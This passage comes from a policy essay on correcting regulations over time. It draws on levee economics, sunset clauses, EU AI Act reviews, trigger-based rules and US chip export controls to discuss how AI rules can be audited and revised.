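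Ouazad and Kahn then built a model in which households decide where to live, developers where to build, and the government which areas to protect each decade. They used the census data to estimate how strongly people respond to prices, neighbours and the cost of moving. In the model, a government that can commit to a long-term plan builds levees and then lets them gradually decay, because a promise to maintain them would attract more people to the floodplain. If it instead decides afresh each decade, it builds a much larger system, and three to four times as many people move in.

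That comparison comes from a simulation, not from observing governments with different powers to commit. The mixed results on density are another reason not to rely on the exact multiple, and the working paper has not been peer reviewed. It does support the direction of Kydland and Prescott's argument that governments which can't commit tend to overbuild.

AI could produce the same problem, the charity hazard that Trout warned of, if hospitals and banks come to depend on systems that nobody has properly checked and expect the government to pay for emergency repairs. Kydland and Prescott's example suggests a remedy: restrict building before the houses exist. The equivalent for AI would be to require an audit before a hospital relies on a system for critical work.

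But the history of US compute reporting doesn't fit Ouazad and Kahn's model, which assumes that every government wants to maximise welfare and that the danger is too much protection. Trump rejected Biden's policy rather than adapting it to new circumstances in pursuit of the same goals. When political goals change like this, the danger may instead be too little protection.

A neglected levee may hold back water for many years, but an AI audit programme that stops updating its tests could soon be useless for new models. If customers kept trusting its certificates, letting the programme decay might therefore be worse than closing it.

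### Ways to correct a rule

Dickinson and Frazier suggest using sunset clauses. California put one in AB 1215, which banned facial recognition in police body cameras for three years from January 2020. The ban expired after a bill to make it permanent failed. The clause ended the rule, but a vote on renewal reflects political support, which may have little to do with whether the rule is useful. The ban still lasted more than twice as long as Biden's order, which had no expiry date. A fixed term can reassure companies if they believe legislators will leave the law alone until it ends. But if a reporting duty lapses even briefly, there will be a gap in the records.

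A law can schedule reviews instead of expiring automatically. The EU's AI Act, as adopted, requires the European Commission to review the lists of banned and high-risk uses every year and to carry out broader evaluations from 2028. Yet the largest correction so far, the postponement of the duties for high-risk uses, came through a separate law when the technical standards were late. The reviews may still improve the Act, but this correction was needed before the broader evaluations were due.

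A review also doesn't change a statute by itself. Winter and Bullock point out that the Act lets officials update many details but leaves its core definitions fixed. The Act regulates models, for example, and it is often unclear when a modified model counts as a new one. Commission guidance from July 2025 generally treats a company as the provider of a modified model if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. That reduced the uncertainty, but only legislators can change the Act to regulate companies instead of models.

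If-then rules can use a trigger to end a measure as well as to start one. The trigger removes the need for a new decision, but legislators can still make one before the trigger is met. Choi, Schlom and Zhu give the example of an American tax credit for clean electricity that was to phase out once emissions from power generation had fallen far enough. In July 2025, Congress cut the credit short for wind and solar power.

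AI law offers even less evidence. The AI Diffusion Rule restricted exports of some model weights and had an adjustable compute threshold for which models it covered, according to *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies. The Bureau of Industry and Security abandoned the rule before companies had to comply, so nobody learned whether the adjustment worked. The threshold was also based on computing rather than on what a model could do. Companies have used dangerous abilities as triggers in their voluntary policies, but they can rewrite those policies. A law based on abilities would need a test that stays informative as models improve, and an assessor the developer doesn't control.

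A contract could use a trigger more easily than a general law could. In 2020 the US government ordered 100 million doses of Pfizer's COVID vaccine, with an option to buy 500 million more. Similarly, it could pay an evaluator for a few audits now and agree a price for many more if models reach a stated level of ability. The evaluator would have some guaranteed income, and the government would pay for the larger programme only if it was needed.

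Legislators can also leave definitions to an agency, which can usually change them faster. The best evidence comes from American controls on AI chips. In October 2022, BIS restricted exports to China of chips that combined high performance with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia then designed the H800, a chip with slower connections, for Chinese customers. BIS changed the definition about a year later, in October 2023. That was well within the 20 months that made early action worthwhile in the earlier example of a rule based on the wrong variable.

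An agency can loosen a definition as easily as tighten it, though, and a quick correction can't reverse everything that happened under the old definition. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800 chips, and BIS had no way to recall the ones Nvidia had already sold when it tightened its definition.
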